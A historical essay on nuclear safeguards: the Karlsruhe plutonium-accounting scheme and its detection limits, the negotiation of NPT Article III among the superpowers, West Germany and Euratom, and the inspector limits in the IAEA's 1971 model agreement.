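When a cask of spent fuel arrived, an inspector would check its seal, count the fuel bundles and read their identification marks through the water of the storage pool. An instrument on the crane would then record each bundle moved to the cell where the fuel was chopped up and dissolved in acid. Radiation detectors on the walls of that cell would show whether anyone had taken fuel out another way. The inspectors would measure the level, density and temperature of the solution in the input tank and have a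 sample analysed. At the other end of the plant, they would watch the plutonium being bottled, then weigh, sample and seal every bottle.

Most of the plan dealt with ways an operator could cheat. He might draw solution out of the input tank while it was filling, when the rising level would hide the loss. The scientists proposed sensors on the pipes around the tank to detect any flow, and a television camera to show whether anyone had added a pipe or removed a sensor. An operator might also give the inspectors a sample from a tank containing less plutonium. They would therefore mark the sample bottles, have them loaded in a known order in front of a camera, and check when liquid had flowed through each sampling line.

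The gauges on the input tank worked by air pressure, and an operator could falsify a reading by letting some of the air escape. Hagen and colleagues found no reasonable way to monitor this automatically, so someone would have to inspect the equipment whenever the inspectors took a measurement. They suggested covering some parts with special paint that would show tampering.

They estimated that one inspector and two technicians could do the work, not counting the time needed to evaluate the data. The annual cost would be about 470,000 marks, or about 3 per cent of the cost of reprocessing. Instruments accounted for less than a tenth of this, and laboratory analysis for more than half. To save money, inspectors could mix samples from several batches and analyse the mixture, with little loss of accuracy. Because laboratory analysis was the largest cost, replacing people with machines would have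 saved less than the political debate suggested.

The expected accuracy was high. In a 50-day campaign the plant would process 52 kilograms of plutonium, and the standard deviation of the balance would be about 150 grams, or 0.3 per cent. Although the waste contained only about 500 grams of plutonium, it contributed more to this uncertainty than the main flow did, because the inspectors could measure that amount only to within about 25 per cent.

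The low total also depended on random errors cancelling out. The scientists assumed an error of about 1 per cent in the volume of each batch of dissolved fuel, with some of the 150 batches measured too high and others too low. A wrongly calibrated tank gives the same error every time, so its errors add up. Hagen and colleagues pointed out this difference and admitted that some systematic errors are normally unknown.

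### How large a loss the accounts reveal

Inspectors need a rule for deciding when a shortfall is too large to be measurement error. If nothing is missing, the MUF scatters around zero and exceeds 1.65 standard deviations in only 5 per cent of balances, so inspectors can set the alarm at that level if they accept false alarms at that rate. If someone has taken material, the MUF scatters around the amount taken. That amount must be another 1.65 standard deviations above the alarm level for the MUF to fall below the level only 5 per cent of the time. A loss must therefore exceed about 3.3 standard deviations for inspectors to detect it 95 per cent of the time with 5 per cent false alarms.

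An illustrative plant handles 400 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent. The standard deviation for a year is 4 kilograms, so a yearly balance reliably reveals losses of about 13 kilograms. If the operator takes stock every six months, each balance covers 200 kilograms, the standard deviation falls to 2 kilograms, and the detectable loss is about 6.6 kilograms.

The obvious benchmark is 8 kilograms of plutonium, which the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb, a figure it also gave in a 1985 technical account of its methods. The Agency plans for a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent and a false alarm rate below 5 per cent, so the rule of 3.3 standard deviations matches the stricter end of its goals. On these figures, yearly stocktaking at the illustrative plant could miss the loss of 8 kilograms, while half-yearly stocktaking would probably detect it.

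The example assumes that the error is proportional to the plutonium processed and ignores errors in the stocktaking itself, which would make frequent balances less useful. It also treats the errors of the two half-years as independent and assumes that the operator's records are honest or that the inspectors can check them. The 1 per cent is an assumption too. With the 0.3 per cent that the scientists expected at WAK, a yearly balance would reveal a loss of about 4 kilograms.

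A thief could also divide the plutonium between two periods. If he took 4 kilograms in each half-year, each balance would have a 64 per cent chance of raising the alarm, and the chance that at least one did so would be about 87 per cent. That is still a serious risk for a government to take, but it is below the 95 per cent that half-yearly stocktaking seemed to offer.

An alarm does not prove theft either. Hagen and colleagues listed five sources of MUF: systematic measurement errors, material stuck to equipment walls, unmeasured losses, misread instruments and diversion. They doubted that inspectors could make firm statements about diversion until they had studied the MUF of working plants. Yet their rule for WAK had inspectors claim too much. If the shortfall lay within the 95 per cent range for measurement errors, inspectors were to state with 95 per cent probability that nobody had withdrawn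 anything. But if an operator took 300 grams in a campaign, the shortfall would stay within that range about half the time.

The Karlsruhe targets were also loose by the standard the IAEA later adopted. Häfele's group wanted instruments that could measure plutonium in fuel pins to within 0.4 per cent. It chose this figure because the errors would then add up to 10 kilograms of plutonium a year at the output it expected from German fuel factories in the early 1970s. If 10 kilograms is one standard deviation, inspectors could count on detecting a loss only if it reached 33 kilograms, enough for four bombs.

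### Larger plants

Losses are harder to detect in larger plants. According to *Control of Proliferation*, a chapter of a 1977 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the cheapest reprocessing plants would handle 15,000 kilograms of plutonium a year or more. Allied-General had already built one of that size at Barnwell, South Carolina. Under American accounting rules, with a balance every six months, the operator of such a plant could be 95 per cent confident of detecting a loss only if it exceeded 120 kilograms. Someone who took 10 kilograms in six months would run about a 5 per cent risk of detection. The IAEA expected its own balances to be less accurate.

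| Plant and period | Plutonium processed | Standard deviation | Loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALKEM trial, one production run | 5 kg | 0.008 kg | 0.03 kg |
| WAK plan, one 50-day campaign | 52 kg | 0.15 kg | 0.5 kg |
| Illustrative plant, half a year | 200 kg | 2 kg | 6.6 kg |
| Illustrative plant, one year | 400 kg | 4 kg | 13 kg |
| Plant of Barnwell's size, half a year | 7,500 kg | not stated | 120 kg |

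The Karlsruhe method therefore worked best in the small plants where its inventors tried it. At Barnwell, material accounting could still deter a government from large-scale theft, but it could not protect against the theft of enough material for a single bomb. *Control of Proliferation* repeats a maxim that sums up the usual response: "what one cannot measure one must watch". The IAEA also accepted this limit. For some large plants, it based the quantity that accounting alone should detect on what the measurements could achieve, which put it above 8 kilograms. It argued that this was not a failure, because inspectors would still have some chance of noticing smaller losses.

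### Black boxes

Sealed instruments that would do the inspectors' work became known as black boxes. They appealed to West German industry more than any other part of the proposal, because companies worried that inspectors might take their secrets home. In 1968 Häfele's group expected most of the measuring instruments to be ready by the end of 1970, and hoped to have tamper-proof storage and transmission of their readings by the end of 1971.

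The measuring instruments improved considerably, but none became trustworthy enough to work unsupervised. A black box stands in the inspected operator's own building, where the operator can cut its power, block its view or feed it a false signal. None of the instruments at ALKEM was tamper-proof. By 1970 Hagen and colleagues had concluded that purely technical protection in an existing plant would be either expensive or unsatisfactory. A camera can guard a sensor, but someone then has to guard the camera and look at its pictures.

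In 1977 engineers were still designing the surveillance equipment that the IAEA needed. According to *Control of Proliferation*, it would be another three to five years before some devices could send the Agency encrypted reports in real time. Making the devices reliable was as hard as keeping their reports secret, and even one false alarm suggesting that a country was stealing plutonium could cause a diplomatic crisis. The equipment would therefore be expensive, according to the report.

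Eight years later the IAEA was using seals, cameras, closed-circuit television and radiation monitors to support its accounts and inspectors rather than replace them. Its list of possible irregularities included failed lights, blocked views and inconclusive film. At a reprocessing plant with a capacity of 200 tonnes a year, it needed inspectors around the clock during operations and about 850 man-days of inspection a year. That plant was five times the size of WAK, so the figure is not directly comparable with the three people in the Karlsruhe plan. But the black boxes were supposed to remove the need for constant human presence.

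At enrichment plants, inspectors tried to treat the whole building as a black box, staying out of the centrifuge hall and measuring only the nuclear material that went in and came out. This protected the machines that West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands most wanted to hide, but an operator could rearrange some of the centrifuges to make bomb-grade uranium and supply them with undeclared uranium. The undeclared uranium could enter the hall with new equipment, which inspectors had no right to check, and the inspectors' accounts were not accurate enough to reveal the diversion.

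The IAEA considered monitoring every opening in the walls but found that this would be complex, costly and intrusive. By 1985 it had worked out a plan with several governments for occasional brief visits to the hall at short notice, which were less of a burden for this kind of plant than monitoring the walls.

### Ten days and six months

An alarm is useful only if it comes before a state can turn stolen material into a weapon. The time this takes is called the critical time, and for plutonium it is very short. The IAEA estimated that turning plutonium metal into bomb parts would take seven to ten days. Plutonium leaves a plant like WAK as a nitrate solution, which would first have to be converted to metal, but this would add weeks at most.

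Häfele's group had proposed stocktaking once or twice a year and acknowledged that six to twelve months could pass before inspectors discovered a theft. A government that removed plutonium just after a stocktaking could have a weapon long before the next one. Even with stocktaking every six months, the delay could be about eighteen times as long as a critical time of ten days.

Taking stock often enough to match a ten-day critical time would require an operator to stop and wash out the plant about 36 times a year, which no commercial company would accept. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, 36 balances would also produce nearly two false alarms a year at every plant. The Karlsruhe group did not yet have a way to make the method quick while keeping it cheap and unobtrusive.

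The scientists knew this and looked for ways to measure the material inside a running plant. One was to calculate how much plutonium each machine should hold at a given rate of production. At ALKEM the calculations fitted the measurements fairly well. However, the amount in the machines could vary widely at the same rate of production, so an operator could hide a theft by changing that amount. Inspectors would also need detailed knowledge of the plant, which the scheme was meant to avoid.

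A more promising idea was to add a tracer, a small amount of material with a different mix of isotopes, and measure how long it took to come out. The longer it took, the more plutonium was in the plant. Hagen and colleagues proposed a version for reprocessing plants that used the natural differences between batches of fuel. Inspectors would not have to stop the plant or go inside it. However, the estimate would be accurate only to within 2 to 10 per cent, and the method needed two to three more years of development.

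American laboratories tried instead to measure material continuously at every stage of production. In the 1970s scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia studied on paper a fuel factory that would handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. They estimated that such a system would have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a single theft of 100 to 200 grams, with very few false alarms. It would be less effective in a reprocessing plant, where the material flows continuously instead of in batches. It would also give anyone reading the instruments a running record of the production process, which West German companies did not want foreign inspectors to have.

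By 1985 the IAEA was combining occasional stocktaking with frequent checks by inspectors. It aimed to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about four weeks, but operators of reprocessing plants took stock only about twice a year. Between stocktakings, inspectors watched operators take measurements and checked the plutonium store every two to three weeks. At factories making plutonium fuel, the kind of plant where Häfele's group had tested its method, inspectors came once or twice a month and kept their own records of the material at each stage of production. The IAEA warned that inspectors there might need unrestricted access to the production area at all times.

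## How ratification came to depend on a safeguards agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty at a disarmament conference in Geneva. West Germany had no seat there and did not belong to the United Nations, so it had to work through Washington, NATO and Euratom. The Americans listened from an early stage. Their chronology, published by the National Security Archive, lists contacts with West German diplomats about the treaty on 29 and 31 January and on 3 and 7 February 1967.

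Washington needed an article on inspection that Moscow would accept and Bonn would ratify. Soviet negotiators preferred no article at all to one that recognised Euratom, because every member of Euratom also belonged to NATO. They asked who would trust the inspections if some Arab states founded an "Arabatom". Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, trusted Euratom's inspectors but wondered how to convince 120 other countries.

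American officials also disagreed among themselves. The State Department's European desk defended Euratom, while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department wanted a strong IAEA. Former officials recalled that these arguments were often fiercer than the talks with the Soviets.

### The drafts of Article III

The negotiators went through four versions in 1967 before they settled the text in January 1968.

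| Version | Inspection in the Euratom states | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 1967 | By the IAEA, after a transition in which it could check Euratom's system or inspect alongside it | "As soon as practicable" |
| 3 April 1967 | By Euratom, with the IAEA verifying that its inspections work; nuclear material only | The IAEA takes over if there is no agreement after three years |
| 25 April 1967 | As on 3 April | No takeover by the IAEA |
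| 1 September 1967 | Under IAEA rules, by agreement with states singly or together | 24 months to reach an agreement, with no takeover |
| 18 January 1968 | On terms set by an agreement with the IAEA, which states may conclude singly or together; nuclear material only | Talks within 180 days, agreement in force 18 months after they begin, with no takeover |

The January draft softened a text that the two superpowers had agreed in November 1966. The State Department had added the words "as soon as practicable" because it expected trouble with Bonn, but on 10 February the Euratom Commission told the member governments that it rejected the draft.

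This refusal was valuable to Bonn because the member governments disagreed. The Dutch favoured IAEA inspection and tried to organise Belgium and Luxembourg as a counterweight to West Germany. The Italians first thought the question a detail, then sided with Bonn. France did not mind IAEA inspectors as long as they stayed out of France, and it wanted West Germany bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it avoided giving Bonn a European excuse for staying out. But the Euratom treaty made the Commission responsible for judging whether a member's agreements with outsiders were compatible with Community law. The Commission's objection therefore gave Bonn a legal obstacle to cite, when its own objections could be dismissed as German obstinacy.

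The Americans made substantial concessions in their draft of 3 April. They limited inspection to nuclear material, not the plants themselves, and recognised Euratom as an international inspectorate for the first time since their draft of August 1965. Adrian Fisher, in his *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, had suggested to Rusk that an ally, perhaps West Germany or Belgium, might present as its own a text on verifying Euratom's safeguards. But the Atomic Energy Commission had insisted, against the State Department's advice, on the clause letting the IAEA take over after three years.

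West German critics called this clause the "guillotine". It would have reversed the bargaining positions, because the IAEA could have waited three years and then inspected on its own terms. The Dutch hinted that they could now join the treaty. At a meeting of Euratom ministers on 10 April, Brandt called the draft a step in the right direction, which pleased the Italians, who were keen to sign. He then persuaded the other ministers to accept a formula that in effect allowed only Euratom's inspectors into their countries. Two days later *Soviets Continue to Denounce American Interpretation of Nonproliferation Treaty* (Thomas Hughes, 1967), an American intelligence note, reported that Moscow wanted Article III to mention only the IAEA.

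The Americans dropped the guillotine clause on 25 April, after consultations with the West Germans. Brandt presented the new draft to the Bundestag two days later, and the Soviet delegation in Geneva rejected it the same day. In May Rusk sent Brandt a plan under which the United States would first argue for the April text, then consult its allies, and might finally submit the text in Geneva. If the Soviet Union still insisted on the IAEA alone, the Americans would blame the failure on the Soviet refusal to accept inspectors at home. It is unclear how seriously Washington meant this plan, and it soon took a quite different course.

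### The draft that had two authors

In the summer of 1967 the American negotiator William Foster and his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, held secret talks in Geneva without telling Bonn. On 24 August their governments presented a joint draft of the treaty with Article III left blank. The two delegations had already worked out a text for the article, but neither government had approved it. Rusk had also promised Brandt not to change the American draft without consulting him.

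To solve both problems, the Americans sent the text to Washington as a Soviet proposal, and the Soviets sent it to Moscow as an American one. Bonn received it on 1 September as Roshchin's work. George Bunn, one of the American negotiators, revealed the trick only twenty years later. Rusk had apparently known about it.

The Soviets had made a real concession in the text, which allowed states to negotiate with the IAEA "together with other states", a phrase that referred to Euratom without naming it. Robert Schaetzel (1967) accepted the "Soviet" draft for this reason in *Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, an American aide-memoire of 5 October to the European commissioner Edoardo Martino. He thought the non-nuclear Euratom states could negotiate as a group and obtain a satisfactory form of verification. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to a slightly modified version.

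West Germany, Italy and the Commission did not. At a meeting on 3 October, the Community's ministers asked the Commission, at Bonn's suggestion, for an opinion and a new draft. A week later West German officials sent Brussels their own text without showing it to Washington. According to the secret minutes of their meeting, they were in a hurry because the Benelux governments were inclined to accept the Soviet text and most of the NATO allies had already followed the American lead.

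Brandt also wrote to Rusk, complaining that the United States had abandoned the April draft. He added new demands, including that the treaty's initial term be no more than five years. American officials began to doubt whether Chancellor Kiesinger meant what he said. The *New York Times* reported that disarmament experts thought West Germany and Italy were trying to kill the treaty.

### Five principles and a Dutch ultimatum

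The Dutch ended the delay. On 24 October Joseph Luns, their foreign minister, announced that the Netherlands would sign alone unless the Euratom states agreed soon. Foster and Roshchin had both encouraged him. If the Dutch had left, Bonn could no longer have presented its demands as those of the Community. Within days negotiators from the five non-nuclear members settled on five principles:

- Inspectors should check nuclear material, not plants.
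- The IAEA should act only on the basis of an agreement with Euratom.
- The IAEA should verify Euratom's inspections.
- The treaty should not impair obligations to supply Euratom.
- There should be no guillotine.

In April the same states had insisted on Euratom inspectors alone, so the third principle was a considerable retreat. For the first time they conditionally accepted that the IAEA would play a part in inspecting their industries. They communicated the principles to the American negotiator as conditions for joining the treaty. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Projet de loi portant approbation des actes internationaux suivants* (1973), the Belgian government's later bill to approve the treaty, treats the principles as an integral part of the negotiations on Article III.

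Early in November the Americans presented the principles and a revised draft to their allies and to Moscow. Roshchin was ready to accept every American change except where one phrase went. He wanted states to accept safeguards "in accordance with" the IAEA's Statute and its safeguards system. The Americans wanted them to accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement" with the IAEA, and the agreement would have to accord with the Statute and the system. The IAEA could have claimed under the Soviet wording that its existing rules applied directly, whereas the American wording gave each state an agreement to negotiate.

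Few people at the time could say what practical difference this would make, but it nearly caused the treaty to fail. Washington consulted its European allies again instead of settling quickly with Moscow. West German officials found eight defects in the American text, and on 20 November Foster complained about a very long list of new German demands. Four days later, in the NATO Council, Bonn, Rome and Brussels insisted on the American wording. The United States then rejected Soviet wording that it could have accepted itself.

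The Soviet delegation gave way early on 18 January 1968, hours before the conference resumed. Observers in Geneva called the concession a miracle, and one thought Brussels would have conceded more if Moscow had held out. The words "as set forth in an agreement" are in the English text that East Germany published in its law gazette, *Gesetzblatt der DDR* (1969).

West Germany and Italy had wanted a limited term for the treaty, with a right to leave when it ended. The superpowers agreed that the treaty would run for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it, but dropped the right to leave at the end of the term. In exchange, the Soviet Union accepted the American text of Article III. West Germany gained the limited term and a rule that amendments would bind only states that ratified them.

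### What the American guiding principles added

The Soviet Union also obtained American guiding principles on how to interpret Article III. The United States cleared them with its European allies, including West Germany, and put them on record in Geneva, at the United Nations and later before the American Senate. Under these principles, all parties had to be able to trust that the safeguards were effective. The IAEA should use existing records and inspections to avoid duplicating work, but it had to be able to satisfy itself that no material had been diverted.

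These principles were hard to reconcile with the five that the Euratom states had adopted. The IAEA could verify another inspectorate's work by reading its reports and testing its methods, but to satisfy itself that no plutonium was missing, it might have to measure the plutonium. Because there were two sets of principles, Bonn and Moscow could each claim that Article III meant what they wanted, and whoever negotiated the agreement with the IAEA would have to choose between the two readings.

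Wolf Häfele's idea of following the material through a plant had meanwhile entered the treaty's preamble. The preamble commits the parties only to supporting research and development, within the IAEA's system, on safeguarding the flow of nuclear material "by use of instruments and other techniques at certain strategic points". It does not oblige the IAEA to confine itself to those points, so Bonn had to obtain that limit elsewhere.

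### Signing without ratifying

On 6 March 1968, days before the Geneva conference had to report to the United Nations, Bonn was still trying to change the treaty. It produced a memorandum with six requests, including one that the nuclear powers' civil industries come under the same inspections. The United States and Britain refused to submit the memorandum to the conference. According to press reports, Bonn also asked for an American guarantee of nuclear fuel. West Germany did not sign the treaty when it opened for signature on 1 July.

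West German officials disagreed about the consequences of staying out of the treaty. After Soviet troops crushed the Prague Spring in August, Kiesinger asked the Foreign Office for an assessment. According to the Wilson Center, the ambassador to NATO thought the treaty's failure would be good for the alliance. The ambassador for disarmament expected a refusal to sign to create a bad atmosphere but do little real damage. An official who tried to reconcile the replies reported that they had no common denominator. Brandt had already told Kiesinger in July that the credibility of the government's détente policy depended on joining.

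The other Euratom states found a compromise that summer. The Euratom treaty required them to show the Commission their draft agreements with outside parties, so they submitted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Commission found no conflict between the aims of the two treaties, but warned that inspections under Article III might hinder the supply and free movement of nuclear material in the Community and affect Euratom's own inspections. The remedy would be an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA on how to verify Euratom's work.

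Belgium signed on 20 August 1968 and declared that it would not ratify until the Commission and the IAEA had reached a safeguards agreement. All five non-nuclear members made similar declarations when they signed. Even the Dutch, who had threatened to sign alone, decided to wait. The Belgian government also saw practical advantages in a joint agreement, which would spare each country from setting up a national inspection system and make the Community a party to an international negotiation.

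By waiting to ratify, the five states also avoided the treaty's deadlines, which applied only to states that had ratified. The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970. A state that had joined by then had 180 days to begin talks with the IAEA and another eighteen months to bring an agreement into force, so its deadline was early March 1972. The Euratom states were still negotiating then. If they had ratified first, they would have missed the deadline, and the IAEA would have had less reason to compromise.

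### The note and declaration of 1969

When Brandt's new government signed the NPT on 28 November 1969, it handed over a note and a declaration. The US Embassy in Bonn (1969) had telegraphed the text of the note to Washington two days earlier. Both documents, reproduced in IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975*, are long and cover subjects from disarmament to the status of East Germany, but their passages on safeguards are precise.

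Bonn announced that it did not intend to ratify the treaty until Euratom and the IAEA had concluded an agreement that met its requirements "both in form and substance". The agreement had to rest on the principle of verification and leave Euratom's tasks unaffected. Inspectors were to apply safeguards only to nuclear material, following the principle of safeguarding its flow at strategic points. The costs were not to place unfair burdens on states without nuclear weapons. Bonn also reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment fell under the treaty's export rules, though an agreement on inspections probably could not have settled that.

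In the treaty's preamble, the members only supported developing the idea of safeguards at strategic points, but in its declaration Bonn insisted on it "in accordance with the letter and the spirit of the Treaty". In the note, Bonn also used the clause in Article III that had held up the negotiations two years earlier. It argued that because the article only referred to agreements with the IAEA, the contents of those agreements had "not yet been laid down".

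Other passages protected industry more broadly. Bonn held that nobody should be able to prohibit a peaceful nuclear activity merely by alleging that it could serve to make weapons. It attached "vital importance" to the American and British offers to open their own civil plants, and maintained that existing contracts to supply Euratom remained in force until the agreement was concluded.

The declaration did not bind the IAEA or the other parties, which had not agreed to it. It worked because they wanted West Germany in the treaty. The Soviet Union cared more about West German membership than about almost any other country's, and the United States feared that other countries would stay out if West Germany did.

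Japan was the most important of these. It signed in February 1970 and made its ratification depend on West Germany's. It insisted on the same treatment as Euratom, since Japanese and West German companies sold to the same customers and neither wanted to face stricter inspections than the other. This helped Bonn in the committee that wrote the IAEA's model agreement, where the two countries pressed together for limits on inspectors. Japan's demand later became a drawback for Bonn, because the IAEA knew that Japan would claim any privilege granted to Euratom. Japan ratified in June 1976.

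### France's price

The Commission needed a mandate from the Council of Ministers before Euratom could negotiate with the IAEA. France had a seat on the Council and demanded something in return. Under the Euratom treaty, inspectors checked civil plants in France just as they did in the other five countries. The French argued that an agreement with the IAEA would change this system, because by verifying Euratom's work the IAEA would gain influence over inspections in France, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no obligation to accept IAEA safeguards. They therefore asked their partners to give France the same privileged position as the other nuclear powers.

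Bonn refused at first, because the French demand would have brought into Euratom the same division that Bonn had complained about in the common market. Equality within Euratom had never been complete, since France had begun to withdraw its plutonium plants at Marcoule from Euratom inspection in 1960, in breach of the treaty. But West German officials feared that formally exempting France would damage European integration. They gave way after concluding that a quarrel with France would damage it more.

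According to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the introduction to the mandate sets out the compromise. Once the agreement with the IAEA entered into force, Euratom's inspectors would check only the peaceful materials and plants that each state declared to the Commission. The five had to declare all the material covered by Article III. France had to declare only what it or the Community had placed under inspection in agreements with other states or international organisations, plus anything else it chose to declare. American uranium in a French reactor would therefore remain under inspection, but France could leave out material that carried no such obligation.

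In return, France stated that it did not intend to draw any industrial or economic advantage from its special position. If a member state or the Commission suspected otherwise, the Council would examine the case. This was a weak remedy, because a West German company would first have had to show that a French competitor had gained from being spared inspection, and France, as a Council member, would have helped judge the case.

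The five also had to agree on what "verification" meant. Bonn had drawn up confidential principles in 1967 and 1968 that would have let the IAEA check Euratom's inspectors without any right to inspect plants itself. The Dutch and Belgians thought the IAEA should also be able to send inspectors occasionally to observe Euratom's at work. Their view prevailed after the Dutch again threatened to act alone.

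Sources differ on the date of the mandate. An editorial note in *International Legal Materials*, which reprinted the *Agreement on Safeguards Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1973), gives 20 December 1971. The Belgian bill and the archive record of the directives themselves, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Note to the Executive Management of Foreign Affairs on Euratom Verification Agreement* (1971), give 20 September 1971. September is almost certainly right, since the talks with the IAEA began in November. The Belgian government dates the opening to 8 November, when the delegates attended a reception in Brussels. Negotiations began the next morning.

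### American fuel

Bonn could not hold out indefinitely, because West German power reactors ran on enriched uranium from the United States and the European centrifuge plants were still far too small to replace it. Without an agreement, the export rule in Article III threatened to stop American deliveries, since Euratom's inspections alone did not satisfy it. The rule applied whether or not the customer had joined the treaty. Bonn had got rid of the guillotine clause, but the export rule put similar pressure on it.

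The Euratom states had seen the danger early, so they included supplies among their five principles, and Bonn raised the subject again in 1969. The IAEA was also under pressure, because a treaty that left out the largest nuclear industries in Western Europe would have had little authority. Both sides therefore needed the talks to succeed. They finished on 21 July 1972, after about eight months.

It is harder to say how real the threat to fuel supplies was. The treaty's timetable called for an agreement to be in force by the spring of 1973, eighteen months after the talks began. American deliveries continued even though that deadline was missed. Washington evidently did not want to shut down its allies' reactors while they were moving towards ratification, but it might have acted differently if Bonn had clearly refused to ratify. When the Bundestag voted on the treaty in 1974, the risk to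 fuel supplies helped to persuade some sceptical Christian Democrats to support it.

Détente also weakened Bonn's position. Brandt wanted better relations with the Soviet Union and its allies, and both superpowers urged him to conclude the safeguards talks and ratify soon. While it was negotiating treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, his government could not easily leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty unratified for years over the details of factory inspections.

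### Four years from signing to entry into force

The Community's Council of Ministers approved the agreement on 20 September 1972, and the IAEA's Board approved it two days later. The parties signed it in Brussels on 5 April 1973, as did Denmark and Ireland, which had joined the Communities in January. The West German government sent the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the safeguards agreement to parliament together that year, and the Bundestag approved them on 20 February 1974.

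Another fourteen months passed before the five original non-nuclear members of Euratom all deposited their ratifications on 2 May 1975, three days before the first conference to review the treaty opened in Geneva. Bonn added a new declaration, much shorter than the one of 1969, which left out verification and strategic points because the agreement had dealt with them. It still emphasised that safeguards must not put West German industry at a disadvantage against foreign competitors, and that the American and British offers remained vital.

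The agreement could not yet take effect, because Euratom's own regulations gave its inspectors more latitude than the new system allowed and required different records from companies. The Commission had to rewrite the regulations, which led to long negotiations. Two weeks after the ratifications, France offered to negotiate its own agreement with Euratom and the IAEA. According to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1977)519* (1977), France made this conditional on Britain first signing a similar agreement and on Euratom amending its regulations so that the 1973 agreement could enter into force.

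Britain signed in September 1976. Euratom's new regulation took effect on 15 January 1977 and the safeguards agreement on 21 February. In March, IAEA inspectors made their first visits to West German plants under the treaty.

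## Limits on inspectors in the 1971 model agreement

The Euratom states could not settle their own terms until the IAEA had decided what a safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty should contain. When the treaty came into force in March 1970, the Agency had no model agreement to offer the treaty's first members, because its existing rules covered only single reactors or shipments. In April 1970 the Board of Governors set up a Safeguards Committee, open to every member state, to write one.

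Vestergaard (2016), in *The History of the Starting Point*, counts about 50 participating states and 82 sessions of the Committee between June 1970 and March 1971. Kurt Waldheim, an Austrian diplomat who later became UN secretary-general, chaired the Committee, though according to the IAEA, the Hungarian biochemist Bruno Straub also chaired some meetings. The Board finished its work on the Committee's three reports on 20 April 1971. The IAEA published the text as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), usually called the model agreement or the Blue Book.

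Agreements with individual states have followed the 1971 model agreement almost word for word, so a limit that West Germany obtained in Vienna to protect a fuel factory in Hanau also applied to a research centre outside Baghdad.

### The Committee and its two negotiators

In *Safeguards*, a set of five short accounts by participants, West Germany's chief negotiator, Werner Ungerer (1971), grouped the delegations by their interests. Countries that had ratified the treaty and had little nuclear industry wanted a quick result, and some delegations would have been content with the IAEA's existing rules. Industrial countries that had signed but not ratified wanted new rules. Some of these, such as Japan, belonged to no regional organisation and insisted on getting whatever the Euratom states got. Countries outside the treaty mainly wanted to avoid paying for it, as did a number of developing countries.

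Küntzel (1992) gives the most detailed account, in *Bonn und die Bombe*. He places the superpowers and IAEA staff on one side and West Germany and Japan on the other, with Britain mediating. Ungerer arrived with precise instructions from his government's security council. The Euratom states, including France, prepared for the sessions together, although Euratom itself had no seat. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who led the American delegation, had no clear instructions and largely improvised.

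The Soviet delegation at first strongly opposed strategic points, but it became noticeably restrained after separate talks with the West Germans. Moscow knew that a hard line could put West Germany's ratification at risk, and it wanted to reward Brandt for his new policy towards the East on a question it considered minor.

The bargaining fell to Kratzer and Ungerer, who met in restaurants, in IAEA corridors and on a joint trip to a swimming pool. Kratzer told Küntzel in 1986 that the basic compromise was between the United States and West Germany. He said the Americans wanted to satisfy themselves and could then persuade the Soviets. Küntzel's account rests mainly on interviews like this one, conducted more than fifteen years after the event with men who had reason to credit themselves with the deal.

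Kratzer had come to Vienna to keep the existing rules. The Americans and the British also proposed "timely inspection", which would have matched the frequency of inspections to the critical time for making a bomb, about ten days for plutonium. The delegates shelved this approach early on, and the IAEA's staff suggested instead that reprocessing plants wash out their equipment every three months. Paragraph 28 of the model agreement kept "timely detection" as the aim of safeguards but did not specify a number of days.

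The delegates evidently enjoyed themselves. Peter Kelly, who led the British delegation, recalled receiving a draft marked with the initials MK and the time 08:10. The next morning his team handed over a counter-draft marked PK, 06:35. At the end the negotiators sang a "Safeguards' Song", written by Ungerer, with the chorus "We Agree!".

### What the IAEA may learn and whom it may send

Several clauses of the model agreement address the complaints of 1967 almost point by point. Paragraph 4 requires the IAEA to avoid hampering a country's economic and technological development, to avoid interfering unduly with its plants, and to respect prudent management practices.

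Paragraph 5 restricts what the IAEA may disclose as an organisation, whereas the Statute had already forbidden its staff to disclose what they learned. The IAEA may not give information from inspections to any state, company or person. The Board of Governors and the staff who need the information for their duties may see it, but only as far as the work requires. The IAEA may not publish even summary figures unless the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. This protects details such as a company's scrap rate, but it also means that outsiders can't check how well the inspections work. In 1983 the IAEA acknowledged strong pressure from the press, the public and officials to reveal more.

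Design information was the most delicate subject, because inspectors need to know a plant's layout to choose where to measure. Under paragraph 8, the IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs, and a state can insist that inspectors read particularly sensitive drawings on its own premises. The state does not have to send these drawings to Vienna as long as the IAEA can return to examine them. This protects them from theft at IAEA headquarters, but the Agency's analysts can't compare them with other evidence there.

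Under paragraph 46(b)(iv), the IAEA may, at a state's request, draw a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. A manufacturer could use such an area to shield the machines that press and bake its pellets. Inspectors would measure what entered and left the area, and would have no routine reason to see what happened inside. The accuracy of the balance would therefore depend entirely on those measurements. Because the wording is that such an area "may" be established, a state can ask for one but has no automatic right to it.

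Bonn had worried at least as much about who the inspectors would be. Under paragraphs 9 and 85, the IAEA needs a state's consent to each inspector. The director general sends the state the person's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to reply. The state can refuse or later withdraw its consent, and the model agreement does not require it to give a reason. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the Board.

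The 1971 model agreement let a government keep out inspectors from any country it distrusted. According to Küntzel, the nuclear powers had also accepted a principle of reciprocity, under which a state could reject inspectors from countries that admitted none themselves. This gave the nuclear powers a further reason to open some of their own plants to inspection.

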